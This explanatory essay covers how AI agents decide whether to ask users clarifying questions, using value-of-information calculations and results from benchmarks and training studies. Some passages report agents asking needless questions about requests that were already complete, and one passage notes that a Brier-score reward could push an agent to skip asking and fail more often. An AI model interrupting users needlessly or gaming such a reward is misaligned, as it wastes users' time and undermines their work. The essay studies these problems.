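Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* cites Anthropic's figures on why Claude paused. In 35% of pauses it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it gathered diagnostic information, and in only 13% it clarified a vague request. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions), which the agent needed but hadn't obtained.

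The figures don't measure how many of Claude's questions were necessary, or how often it made a wrong assumption that nobody noticed. To find out, researchers would need to know what each user wanted and whether the finished work provided it.

### How often a question is necessary

Agents may need to ask less often in real work than in benchmarks like HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that require questions and rejected gaps that a developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. The shortened problems in Ambig-SWE were also less detailed than the incomplete problems real users typically write, which more often include code, error messages and file names.

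Agents can often manage without the missing details. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well on the damaged tasks as on the full ones without ever asking. An instruction like "kettle shelf" usually leaves only one sensible thing to do. LHAW also includes many incomplete requests that agents could carry out without asking.

This objection doesn't undermine the finding that agents miss gaps. If a task can't succeed without a fact, failing to ask for it is a mistake, however rare such tasks are. Zhou's test is also less open to the objection because it includes irrelevant facts, which agents were poor at telling apart from relevant ones. But an agent that solves 39% of HiL-Bench tasks wouldn't necessarily fail 61% of ordinary requests.

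Because every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps, the benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone whose request was already complete. Even an accurate agent could do this often. If 10 out of 100 requests lacked an essential fact, and an agent classified both complete and incomplete requests with 89% accuracy (Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy in Ambig-SWE), it would ask about roughly 9 of the 10 incomplete requests and 10 of the 90 complete ones. More than half of the users it questioned would have left out nothing essential.

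## What a question is worth

Interrupting someone whose request is already complete wastes their time, so an agent needs a way to decide which questions to ask. It can estimate how much an answer would raise its chance of success and weigh that gain against the interruption. An answer can also make the agent's forecast more accurate without improving its work, and one benefit can grow while the other shrinks.

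### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before making a decision, not counting the money or effort spent learning it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard illustrated it in *Information Value Theory* (1966) with a company bidding for a contract without knowing its rivals' bids. He asked how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal them.

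Suppose the work would cost the company $100,000, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be $120,000 or $160,000. A bid just under $120,000 always wins and earns about $20,000. A bid just under $160,000 wins half the time and earns about $30,000 on average, so it is better. With the clairvoyant's help, the company would earn about $20,000 or $60,000, an average of $40,000. The information is therefore worth about $10,000, all of which comes from the cases in which the company changes its bid.

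Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this calculation to agents. The agent holds a probability for each thing the user might mean, and compares two quantities:

value of acting now = expected value of the best action, given what the agent knows

value after asking = Σ P(answer) × expected value of the best action, given that answer

The value of the question is the second minus the first, and the agent asks if it exceeds the cost.

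For the report on active customers, count a correct report as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Without asking, the agent can report on recent purchases, with a 0.54 chance of success, or on open accounts, with a chance of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Acting now is therefore worth 0.54. After an answer, the agent produces whichever report the user wants and gets it right 90% of the time. The value of the question is

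(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) − 0.54 = 0.36.

The agent should ask if 0.36 times the value of success exceeds the cost of the question. If a correct report is worth $50 more to the user than an incorrect one, the question is worth up to $18. If the first reading had a probability of 0.95, asking would raise the chance of success only from 0.855 to 0.9, so the question would be worth up to $2.25.

The value of a question also depends on the agent's other options. In the earlier example of handing over, an error counted as a loss of 4 units and giving the task to a person as a loss of 1. If the agent can't ask about the customer report, its best option is to hand it over, for a loss of 1 unit. Once it has an answer, its best option is to go ahead, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units. The question therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.6 units. If handing over were impossible, the reduction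 would be 0.36 × 4 = 1.44 units.

All these figures assume the agent uses the reply. If it acts on the reply only 80% of the time and otherwise counts recent purchases, the gain falls from 0.36 to 0.288. An agent that overlooks the ambiguity expects a 0.9 chance of success with or without an answer, so it wrongly calculates that the question is worth nothing.

### Answers that change nothing

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a well-known proof that information can't have negative value, leaving aside whatever it takes to obtain it, for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. The agent's beliefs after an answer equal, on average, its beliefs before asking, so the expected value of any fixed action is the same whether or not the agent asks. The question's value comes entirely from answers that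 would lead the agent to switch to a better action, so it is zero if the agent would take the same action after every possible answer.

A question can also be worthless alone but valuable together with another. Suppose a request has two independent gaps, and the agent has a 50% chance of guessing each correctly. With both facts, it succeeds 90% of the time. The penalty is 4 units for an error and 1 for handing the task over.

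| Facts known | Chance of success | Expected cost of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 3.1 | Hand over (cost 1) |
| One | 0.45 | 2.2 | Hand over (cost 1) |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.4 | Act (cost 0.4) |

One answer alone doesn't change the decision, so an agent that considers only the next question will never ask, even though asking both questions would save 0.6 units. Dong and colleagues built agents that look one question ahead. So did Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who acknowledge this as a limitation. The limitation could matter on tasks like those in HiL-Bench, where an agent usually has to fill three to five gaps to succeed.

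### A better result or a better forecast

An answer can sharpen a success forecast even when it doesn't affect the work. Let p be the agent's chance of success given what it knows, and let Z be the answer it might receive. Write P for P(success | Z), the chance of success once the agent knows the answer. Assume the agent is perfectly calibrated and does the same work whatever the answer is.

Without the answer, the agent forecasts p, and its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) = p − p². With the answer, it forecasts P, and its expected score is the average of P(1 − P). The average of P over all possible answers is p, so this equals p − E[P²], where E means the average. Learning Z therefore lowers the expected Brier score by

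(p − p²) − (p − E[P²]) = E[P²] − p² = Var(P(success | Z)).

A question's value is the variance of the forecast across its possible answers. It is zero if every answer implies the same chance of success, and it grows as the answers better separate likely successes from likely failures.

In a variant of the customer report, the agent can reach only purchase records, so it has to report on recent purchases whatever the user meant. Its chance of success is 0.9 if the user meant recent purchases, which has a probability of 0.6, and zero otherwise. When a colleague tells it which reading the user meant, its Brier score falls from 0.248 to 0.054, but its success rate stays at 0.54. The fall in the Brier score equals the variance of the chance of success, 0.6 × 0.9² − 0.54² ≈ 0.194.

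In the original example, the agent can use the answer to produce the right report. The table compares the three cases, assuming perfect calibration in each.

| Case | Success rate | Forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't ask | 0.54 | always 0.54 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| It learns the reading but can't act on it | 0.54 | 0.9 or 0 | 0.054 | 0.93 |
| It learns the reading and acts on it | 0.90 | always 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.50 |

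The agent that uses the answer does far better work than the one that can't use it, but has a worse Brier score. It turns likely failures into likely successes, so it has fewer failures to predict. It makes the same forecast for every request, so its AUROC is no better than chance.

Asking can reduce discrimination on a mixture of tasks. On the earlier set of 100 tasks, half of them ambiguous, an agent that stated its true chances of success had an AUROC of 0.72. If the agent asks about every ambiguous request, each of the 100 tasks has a 0.9 chance of success. Expected successes rise from 72 to 90 and the Brier score improves from 0.169 to 0.090, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because every task now has the same forecast.

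Asking can also worsen the Brier score. Suppose an agent succeeds 5% of the time without a missing fact and 50% of the time with it. If the agent is calibrated and doesn't ask, its expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048, because it can predict failure with confidence. If it asks, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Developers who rewarded this agent only for its Brier score would encourage it not to ask, even though it would then fail 95% of the time.

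A sharper forecast can lead to better decisions even when the user's answer doesn't help the agent produce the report. In the variant with purchase records only, the agent could hand over the task when it learns that the user meant open accounts. With the same costs as before, its expected cost falls from 1 unit to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

### Information gain and value

Many methods choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

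H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The two readings of "active" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. Asking the user which one they meant reduces it to zero.

Suppose the user will present the report on either Tuesday or Thursday, with equal probability, and the agent will finish in time for both. Asking about the day gains one bit of information, slightly more than asking about "active", but it has no effect on success. An agent that maximizes information gain over everything it doesn't know about the user would ask about the day first. It could avoid this by measuring only its uncertainty about "active", but then it would already have to know which uncertainty matters.

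Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is the special case of the value of information in which the agent is rewarded only for certainty about the user's intent, asking questions carries no penalty, and acting reveals nothing. Some developers use information gain as a training signal, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026).

To compare the two approaches, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built two versions of the same agent. Both proposed five possible meanings of a request, weighted them, and simulated the user's answers to candidate questions. One version, called REVOIR, estimated how much each question would improve its final response, while the other estimated how much each would reduce its uncertainty. The test requests were trivia questions with several valid interpretations, and a language model scored the responses from 0 to 1.

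With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's best average score was 0.553, after 5.6 questions per request. The version based on information gain asked up to 9.1 questions and never scored above 0.540. The difference in scores is small, but the model had little room to improve, since it scored only 0.619 when the researchers showed it the correct answer and had it respond in its own words.

A simpler agent scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions, almost matching REVOIR's 0.544 after about the same number. It used ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates reasoning and actions. Larger models with ReAct asked far fewer questions and did worse than REVOIR. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer, it asked very few questions, which suggests that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the original question, which it might have misunderstood.

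The benefit was clearer in a simulation of household tasks, where a user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when given descriptions of other users as examples. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

### Stakes and confidence thresholds

An agent could also keep asking until its confidence reaches a fixed threshold, such as 90%, but this doesn't account for the stakes. A threshold high enough for guessing an animal may be too low for diagnosing a disease.

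Dong and colleagues tested this with a version of the game 20 Questions. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question, the agent that calculated the value of asking kept asking about diseases for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold had stopped.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two games combined. For each cost, the researchers tried nine settings of the alternative strategies and reported the best one.

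| Cost setting | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the value-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The value-based agent needed no tuning, whereas the best alternative to it changed with the penalty for asking. However, the value-based agent asked too many questions when the penalty was high. If its probabilities are correct, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty does at least as well on average as one that never asks. The score of −0.96 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. In a separate check, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals and less so for diseases.

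Describing in words how much a question burdens the user can also change an agent's behaviour, as it did in LHAW's "busy executive" condition, but the calculation lets a developer see which estimate was wrong.

### Choosing between questions

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) was an early application of this idea to clarifying questions. In one example, someone asks an online forum for help with a setting on an Ubuntu computer. It is useful to ask which version of Ubuntu they have. Asking who made their wifi card is unlikely to help, and asking whether they have one exact version is too narrow, because a "no" leaves most versions possible.

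Rao and Daumé rank each question by

Σ P(answer) × usefulness of the post with that answer added.

They trained a neural network on about 77,000 forum posts, each with a clarifying question and its answer, to estimate both parts. For a new post, the program took ten candidate questions from similar posts and ranked them. Its rankings agreed with experts' choices better than simpler models' rankings did.

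The formula doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands. Subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking, since the amount would be the same for every question, but without that step the score can't be used to decide whether to ask at all. The network also learned usefulness from which answers belonged to which posts, not from whether an answer led to a solution. The experts seldom agreed on the best question, but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other, so an agent may have several good questions to choose from.

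Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called active feature acquisition, in which a classifier starts with a few facts about a case and can pay for more, much as a doctor orders tests before making a diagnosis. Shihao Ji and Lawrence Carin's *Cost-Sensitive Feature Acquisition and Classification* (2007) addresses this problem. A test usually doesn't change whether the patient has the disease, so its immediate benefit is a better prediction. Measured by the Brier score, that benefit is exactly the variance derived above. Methods for this problem work best with a fixed list of possible tests and records of past results, but an agent with an unusual request may have neither.

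When an agent uses software tools, each tool's specification can supply such a list. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses the fields a tool requires, such as a date or an account number. Its agent, SAGE-Agent, proposes several possible tool calls and marks the fields it can't fill. If a field has a known set of options, the agent treats them as equally likely. It then scores a question by how much the answer would raise the probability of its best call.

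Suppose a user says "cancel my subscription" and has three subscriptions, each of which the agent can pause or end permanently. There are six possible calls, each with a probability of 1/6. If the agent asks which subscription the user means, two calls remain and its best guess has a 1/2 chance of being right, a gain of 1/3. If it asks whether to pause or end the subscription, three calls remain and its best guess has a 1/3 chance of being right, a gain of 1/6. The agent should therefore first ask which subscription the user means.

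Each time SAGE-Agent considers asking about a field again, it subtracts a penalty from the question's value. It stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the probability of its best tool call. In tests with GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, it got the tool and all its fields right in 60% of calls and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best alternative, which was also given the tools' specifications, got 56% right and asked 2.56 questions per task.

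But SAGE-Agent also asked an average of 1.08 questions about requests that were already complete. It asked fewer questions than the alternatives but wasn't much better at recognising when no question was needed. Its score gives every wrong field the same weight, so ending a subscription by mistake counts the same as pausing one by mistake. SAGE-Agent would also miss the gap in the customer report if the database tool had a single field for the whole query, because the specification wouldn't list "active" as something to fill in.

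### Asking, inspecting or assuming

An agent that lacks a fact can also search for it, or go ahead on an assumption and tell the user what it assumed. For the customer report, suppose a search finds last quarter's report half the time, and that report always contains the definition the user wants. Let q be the burden of a question, s the burden of a search, and r the burden of redoing the report after a correction.

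| Plan | Chance of a correct final report | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assume recent purchases and don't mention it | 0.54 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.90 | q |
| Search, and assume if nothing turns up | 0.72 | s |
| Search, and ask if nothing turns up | 0.90 | s + 0.5q |
| State the assumption and wait for a correction | 0.90 | 0.4r |

Searching first is better than asking immediately if the search is less than half as much trouble as the question. Stating an assumption is better than asking if redoing the report is less than 2.5 times as much trouble as the question. This may well be true for a draft report. Stating an assumption isn't an option for deleting files or sending an email to customers, because a correction would come too late.

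The last row also holds only if the user notices every wrong assumption. In Zhou's experiment, 43% of people's replies failed to correct a wrong plan. At that rate, the chance of a correct final report would fall from 0.90 to about 0.75. A prominent note such as "I counted customers who bought something in the past 90 days" might work better than leaving the user to find the problem in a finished report.

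Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested agents with simulated users who corrected unsatisfactory answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method whose combined number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were available. It needed between two and four, and quality stayed about the same. The information-gain version scored 0.58 at its best, compared with REVOIR's 0.57, but needed 6.9 questions and corrections to REVOIR's 3.6. The simulated users were good at recognising wrong answers, so this strategy might be less attractive with real users.

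Stating an assumption also lets the agent give a more useful forecast. The agent can give a 0.9 chance of success if "active" means recent purchases, and zero if it means open accounts. The user knows which meaning applies and can choose the right number.

### Confidence first, then the decision

Whichever option the agent considers, it needs to know how likely it is to succeed without more information. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) estimates this probability first, gives the estimate to the agent, and then lets it decide whether to gather information. In the paper, each step spent gathering information multiplies the reward for eventual success by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.8, each step reduces the reward by 20%.

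The first experiment used a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can open a box to check it or commit to a guess. The rule is to commit if the most likely box has a probability above a threshold γ, and otherwise to check that box. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed this rule in 94% of games when it was given the probabilities and could reason before acting. Without the probabilities, it followed the rule in 23% of games.

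Ding and colleagues call the rule optimal, which is true for two boxes but not always for three. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is 0.55. The rule requires a check, since 0.5 is below 0.55. Following it earns 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.55² ≈ 0.43 on average, while guessing immediately earns 0.5. The experiment still shows that the model can make this kind of comparison when it has the numbers.

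The next experiment used trivia questions from a dataset called PopQA. The model could answer from memory or first retrieve a document. It should retrieve if

γ × p_ret ≥ p_da,

where p_ret is its chance of answering correctly after retrieval and p_da is its chance of answering correctly straight away. Applied to the customer report, with a question to the user in place of retrieval, the rule becomes γ × 0.9 ≥ 0.54. The agent should ask if γ is at least 0.6. An agent that wrongly puts p_da at 0.9 would ask only if questions were free.

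Qwen3-8B estimated p_da very poorly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.618. Ding and colleagues cut this to 0.029 by fitting a curve to the model's past results that converts each stated confidence into the success rate that usually goes with it. They then gave the model the corrected estimate and let it decide whether to retrieve.

| Strategy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Reward after costs |
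|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides without the estimate | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with the estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The calibration error fell by 95%, but the reward rose by only 0.010. Most of the drop in calibration error probably came from lowering the estimates overall, since the model could answer only 22.6% of the questions from memory. Like Kaddour and colleagues' rescaling, the curve doesn't reorder the estimates.

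The agent still needed some ability to tell the questions apart. If it had estimated 0.226 for every question, it would have been well calibrated on average. But it would have retrieved whenever γ was above 0.39 and earned a reward of about 0.26, less than either version of the model did.

In the last experiment, the agent had to load a data file without knowing its format, such as which character separated the columns. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess and run its code. File names hinted at the format, and a small program trained on earlier files turned each name into probabilities.

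Ding and colleagues trained one agent with these probabilities and one without. The agent trained without them always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when the penalty for running code was small. The other agent sometimes tried the code first, depending on the penalties. It earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent without the probabilities, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the four penalty settings.

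The reward depended on the quality of the probabilities. It fell to 0.251 when the researchers replaced them with equal probabilities for every format, and to 0.203 when they gave the agent 95% confidence in wrong formats. Being confidently wrong did more harm than having no information, and an agent that overlooks an ambiguity is in a similar position to the confidently wrong agent.

### The order of the steps

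Calibrate-Then-Act has the agent make its estimate before it searches for information. But the customer report seems to require the opposite order, since the agent can't forecast well until it knows what "active" means. This looks circular, because the agent also needs a forecast to decide whether to ask.

Separating the provisional forecast from the final one removes the circle. The agent can proceed as follows:

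1. It searches the files and tools that are cheap to check.
2. It makes a provisional forecast of its chance of success if it starts work without asking. For the customer report, this is 0.54.
3. For each question it could ask, it estimates its average chance of success after an answer. For the question about "active", this is 0.9.
4. If the gain is worth more than the best question costs, it asks that question, takes account of the reply and returns to step 2.
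5. When no question is worth its cost, it commits to a final forecast. This is 0.9 if it has asked, or 0.54 if asking was too expensive.

The provisional forecast doesn't have to anticipate the answer. It only has to reflect the fact that the agent doesn't know it.

However, an agent can't decide whether to ask based on its chance of success alone. It could also have a 0.54 chance on a task that is fully specified but difficult, where asking the user a question wouldn't help. It therefore needs the estimate from step 3 as well. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the agent reports several measures of uncertainty at each step instead of one.

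Researchers also have to score the two forecasts against different outcomes. The final forecast is about the attempt the agent makes, while the provisional forecast is about an attempt without asking, which never happens if the agent asks. Scoring the provisional forecast only on tasks where the agent didn't ask would be misleading, because those are the tasks where it saw little need to. A fair test has to have the agent attempt some tasks without asking, whether or not it chose to ask.

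Splitting the forecast solves the logical problem but doesn't help an agent that fails to notice a gap. A correction learned from past failures could lower the agent's provisional forecast enough to prompt a closer look, though it wouldn't identify the missing fact. Another approach is to have a separate agent look for gaps. In *Ask or Assume*, a system of this kind built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4% of a set of incomplete software problems, significantly more than a single agent did.

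### When to stop asking

The loop above ends when no remaining question is worth its cost. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, measure how well models judge this point. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives a model an ambiguous request and a simulated user with one hidden intent. The model can ask up to five questions. Its reward is

1 if it identifies the intent (otherwise 0) − cost of the words it produces − penalties,

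with penalties for questions that are redundant or don't help to distinguish the possible intents.

Regret is how far this reward falls below that of a reference planner, a program that knows the possible intents and the facts that distinguish them. Normalized regret is regret divided by the planner's gain over answering immediately. A score of 0 means the model matches the planner, 1 means it does no better than answering immediately, and anything above 1 means it does worse. The table shows four of the models tested on factual questions.

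| Model | Intent identified | Questions asked | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the intent about equally often, but Llama 4 Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and lost almost all the benefit of asking. Even the best models achieved less than half of the planner's gain, though the planner has the advantage of a list of possible intents, which the models lack.

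K2-Think V2's result depends heavily on the penalty for words. Its average penalty was 4.58, while identifying the intent can earn at most 1. A user who cared only about the number of interruptions would still rank it last of the four, but by a much smaller margin.

Unclear replies made it harder for the models to know when to stop asking questions. With a cooperative user, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.07 questions on average and earned a reward of 0.57. With a user who sometimes contradicted themselves, it asked 2.33 questions and its reward fell to 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick's reward fell less, from 0.56 to 0.49.

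Product searches were harder still. Of the three models Ta and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Maverick did best, with a normalized regret of 0.99. After costs, asking questions was barely better for it than recommending a product immediately. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01, so both would have done better without asking anything.

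## Training agents to ask

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask better questions if its training tasks leave out facts and include someone who can supply them. Researchers have rewarded models for asking about the missing facts on a checklist, for learning more about the user's goal, and for finding hidden gaps in a task. The trained models ask more useful questions and usually complete somewhat more tasks. Some also start asking questions when the user's request was already complete.

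### Lucky guesses

Developers often reward an agent only for completing a task. Trinh and colleagues object that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement then gets the same score as one that asked about it.

Suppose an agent trains on requests for a report on active customers and receives a reward of 1 for each correct report. When the user means recent purchases, guessing earns as much reward as asking, so the agent can learn the benefit of asking only from the other 40% of requests. Asking still raises the average reward by the 0.36 calculated earlier, so rewarding completion alone could teach an agent to ask if asking carries no penalty and the agent tries it often enough.

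Most training tasks don't meet these conditions. Coding benchmarks usually supply a complete specification and no user, so an agent that stops to ask wastes a step. Asking also helps less when the usual guess is nearly always right, and even a small penalty per question can then cancel the benefit.

If a task has four gaps and an agent asks about each with a probability of 0.25, it finds all four in about one attempt in 256. Nearly all the other attempts fail and earn zero, whether the agent asked three good questions or none. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward the questions themselves.

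### Simulated conversations

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had a language model question a simulated person with hidden preferences. The researchers kept the questions that made a good final response more likely and retrained the model on them, so nobody had to label good questions by hand.

Zhang and Choi applied a similar idea to preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two replies is better. A judge who sees only the first reply may prefer a finished report to a question about what "active" means. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025), they simulated the turns that would follow each reply and judged the reply by the outcome. An immediate report suits only the users who meant recent purchases, while a question can lead to the right report for every user.

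### A checklist of missing facts

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) used a language model to turn ordinary exam questions into incomplete ones. The model removed or blurred important details and listed them in a checklist. In one medical question, it cut the patient's age and history of diabetes and high blood pressure, leaving only chest pain and an unspecified heart trace.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that Hathidara also used, on incomplete maths and medical questions. A larger Qwen model simulated the user, revealed a detail only when asked, and also judged each turn.

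| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole checklist | 1 |
| Gives a correct final answer | 1 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

Zhao and colleagues then tested the model on AskMind, a set of 400 incomplete questions in their AskBench benchmark. The model had up to three turns and had to answer by the third. "Fully informed" in the table means the model had obtained every item on the checklist before it answered. The last column counts conversations in which it asked another question after obtaining every item.

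| Model | Correct | Fully informed | Unnecessary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most questions correctly but was fully informed for only an eighth of its answers. Some of its successes were probably lucky guesses. In others, the missing detail may not have mattered, since the researchers' check of 50 questions found that some removed details weren't decisive.

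The trained model's gain in accuracy doesn't come entirely from asking. Its score on complete medical questions, where nothing was missing, also rose from 65% to 94%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The maths results are better evidence that asking helps, because the model's accuracy rose from 42% to 73% on incomplete questions but only from 76% to 78% on complete ones.

Training also made the model too ready to ask. On a set of everyday instructions called IN3, it asked questions about 94% of the vague instructions, up from 65% before training. But it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The scores for clear instructions are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight of them. Still, the drop is expected, because the model had trained on incomplete questions and had no practice recognising complete ones.

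Zhao and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. This raised accuracy on incomplete questions to only 42.5%, and the model's score on a health-advice benchmark fell from 0.53 to 0.25. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 0.61.

The same judge supplied the rewards and the test scores, so the model could have learned that judge's preferences. With a different judge, the trained model was still well ahead, at 0.645 to 0.424 on a combined score.

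### Rewarding information about the goal

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a separate model, called the clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. The agent works in τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier sees the result and either asks the user a question or decides that none is needed.

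The reward measures how much the exchange helps the clarifier to predict the user's true goal, which the researchers have in writing:

reward = [log P(goal, given the conversation and the answer) − log P(goal, given the conversation)] ÷ length of the goal in tokens

The agent earns a positive reward when the answer to its question makes the true goal more probable. An irrelevant exchange can make the true goal less probable, which earns a negative reward. If the agent doesn't ask, it earns zero.

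In the customer report, asking what "active" means raises the probability of the true reading from 0.6 to 1 for some users and from 0.4 to 1 for others. Ignoring the division by length, the rewards are log(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.51 and log(1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.92. Their average, weighted by how common each kind of user is, is 0.67, which equals the 0.97 bits of entropy found earlier, expressed in natural logarithms. The reward therefore estimates information gain, and it too can be high for questions about details of the goal that don't affect success.

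The researchers trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on 2,676 steps from shop conversations. They then paired it with an agent built on Qwen3-8B and tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
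| Trained on a judge's rating of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the first term of the reward only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| None, but the agent has the full goal | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The trained clarifier stepped in less than a third as often as the untrained one, which is the clearest result. The gains in success are small, about two out of 115 on the shop tasks. The agent had little room to improve, because it completed only 18% of tasks on average even when given the full goal. Across five agents, including stronger ones, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%.

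The row for the first term alone is puzzling because subtracting the second term should make no difference. The training method compares several questions asked at the same point in a conversation, and the second term, the probability of the goal before asking, is the same for all of them. Unless the researchers also changed the reward for not asking, the 7-point gap on airline tasks suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

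### Disagreement between models

The checklist and the information-gain reward both require someone to know what the user wanted. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid this by checking whether different models give the same answer to a request. Their procedure creates training examples automatically:

1. Five language models answer the request, and software groups the answers by meaning.
2. The software calculates the entropy of the groups. An entropy of 0.45 or more suggests that the request needs clarification.
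3. A reasoning model separately judges whether essential information is missing. If the two signals conflict, another model decides.
4. If the request needs clarification, a model writes three possible questions and simulates the user's replies. The five models answer again, and the question that reduces entropy the most becomes the training example.

If four answers agree and one differs, the entropy is −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.50, which is enough to reach the threshold in step 2. The answers can also differ because a question is difficult, even if it is complete. If all five answers define "active" by recent purchases, the entropy is zero and only step 3 can detect that the question left the definition out.

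The researchers used about 10,000 of these examples to train CLAIM, a model with 8 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. On a test set from an earlier method called ClariLM, CLAIM correctly decided whether to ask for 82% of requests, compared with 56% for Qwen3-8B without this training. ClariLM scored 81% but needed about 120,000 training examples. On a more varied test called CLAMBER, CLAIM scored 65% and Qwen3-8B scored 53%.

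CLAIM scores 87% on IN3, slightly below the 88% a model would get by always asking for missing context. The 88% assumes a test of 108 requests, 95 of them vague, which fits the published percentages.

Step 4 did help the model choose what to ask about. Among models trained by imitation alone, it raised the share of questions on the right topic from 43% to 55% on the ClariLM test. But these tests stop at the question, so they don't measure whether an agent would complete more tasks.

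### Finding hidden gaps

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on whole tasks from HiL-Bench, where many gaps become apparent only after work begins. They trained one version of Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on database questions and another on software problems. They used 120 tasks to train each version and kept another 30 of each kind for testing.

Over a whole task, the agent's reward was

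0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + (gaps found ÷ all gaps).

The agent receives the first two amounts each time it asks a question and the last amount at the end. It receives nothing extra for completing the task.

*HiL Bench*, Scale AI's copy of the paper, charts the results. Ask-F1 combines the share of gaps the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were relevant.

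| Test | Untrained | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions, Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software problems, Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Database questions solved | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software problems solved | 1% | – | 7% |

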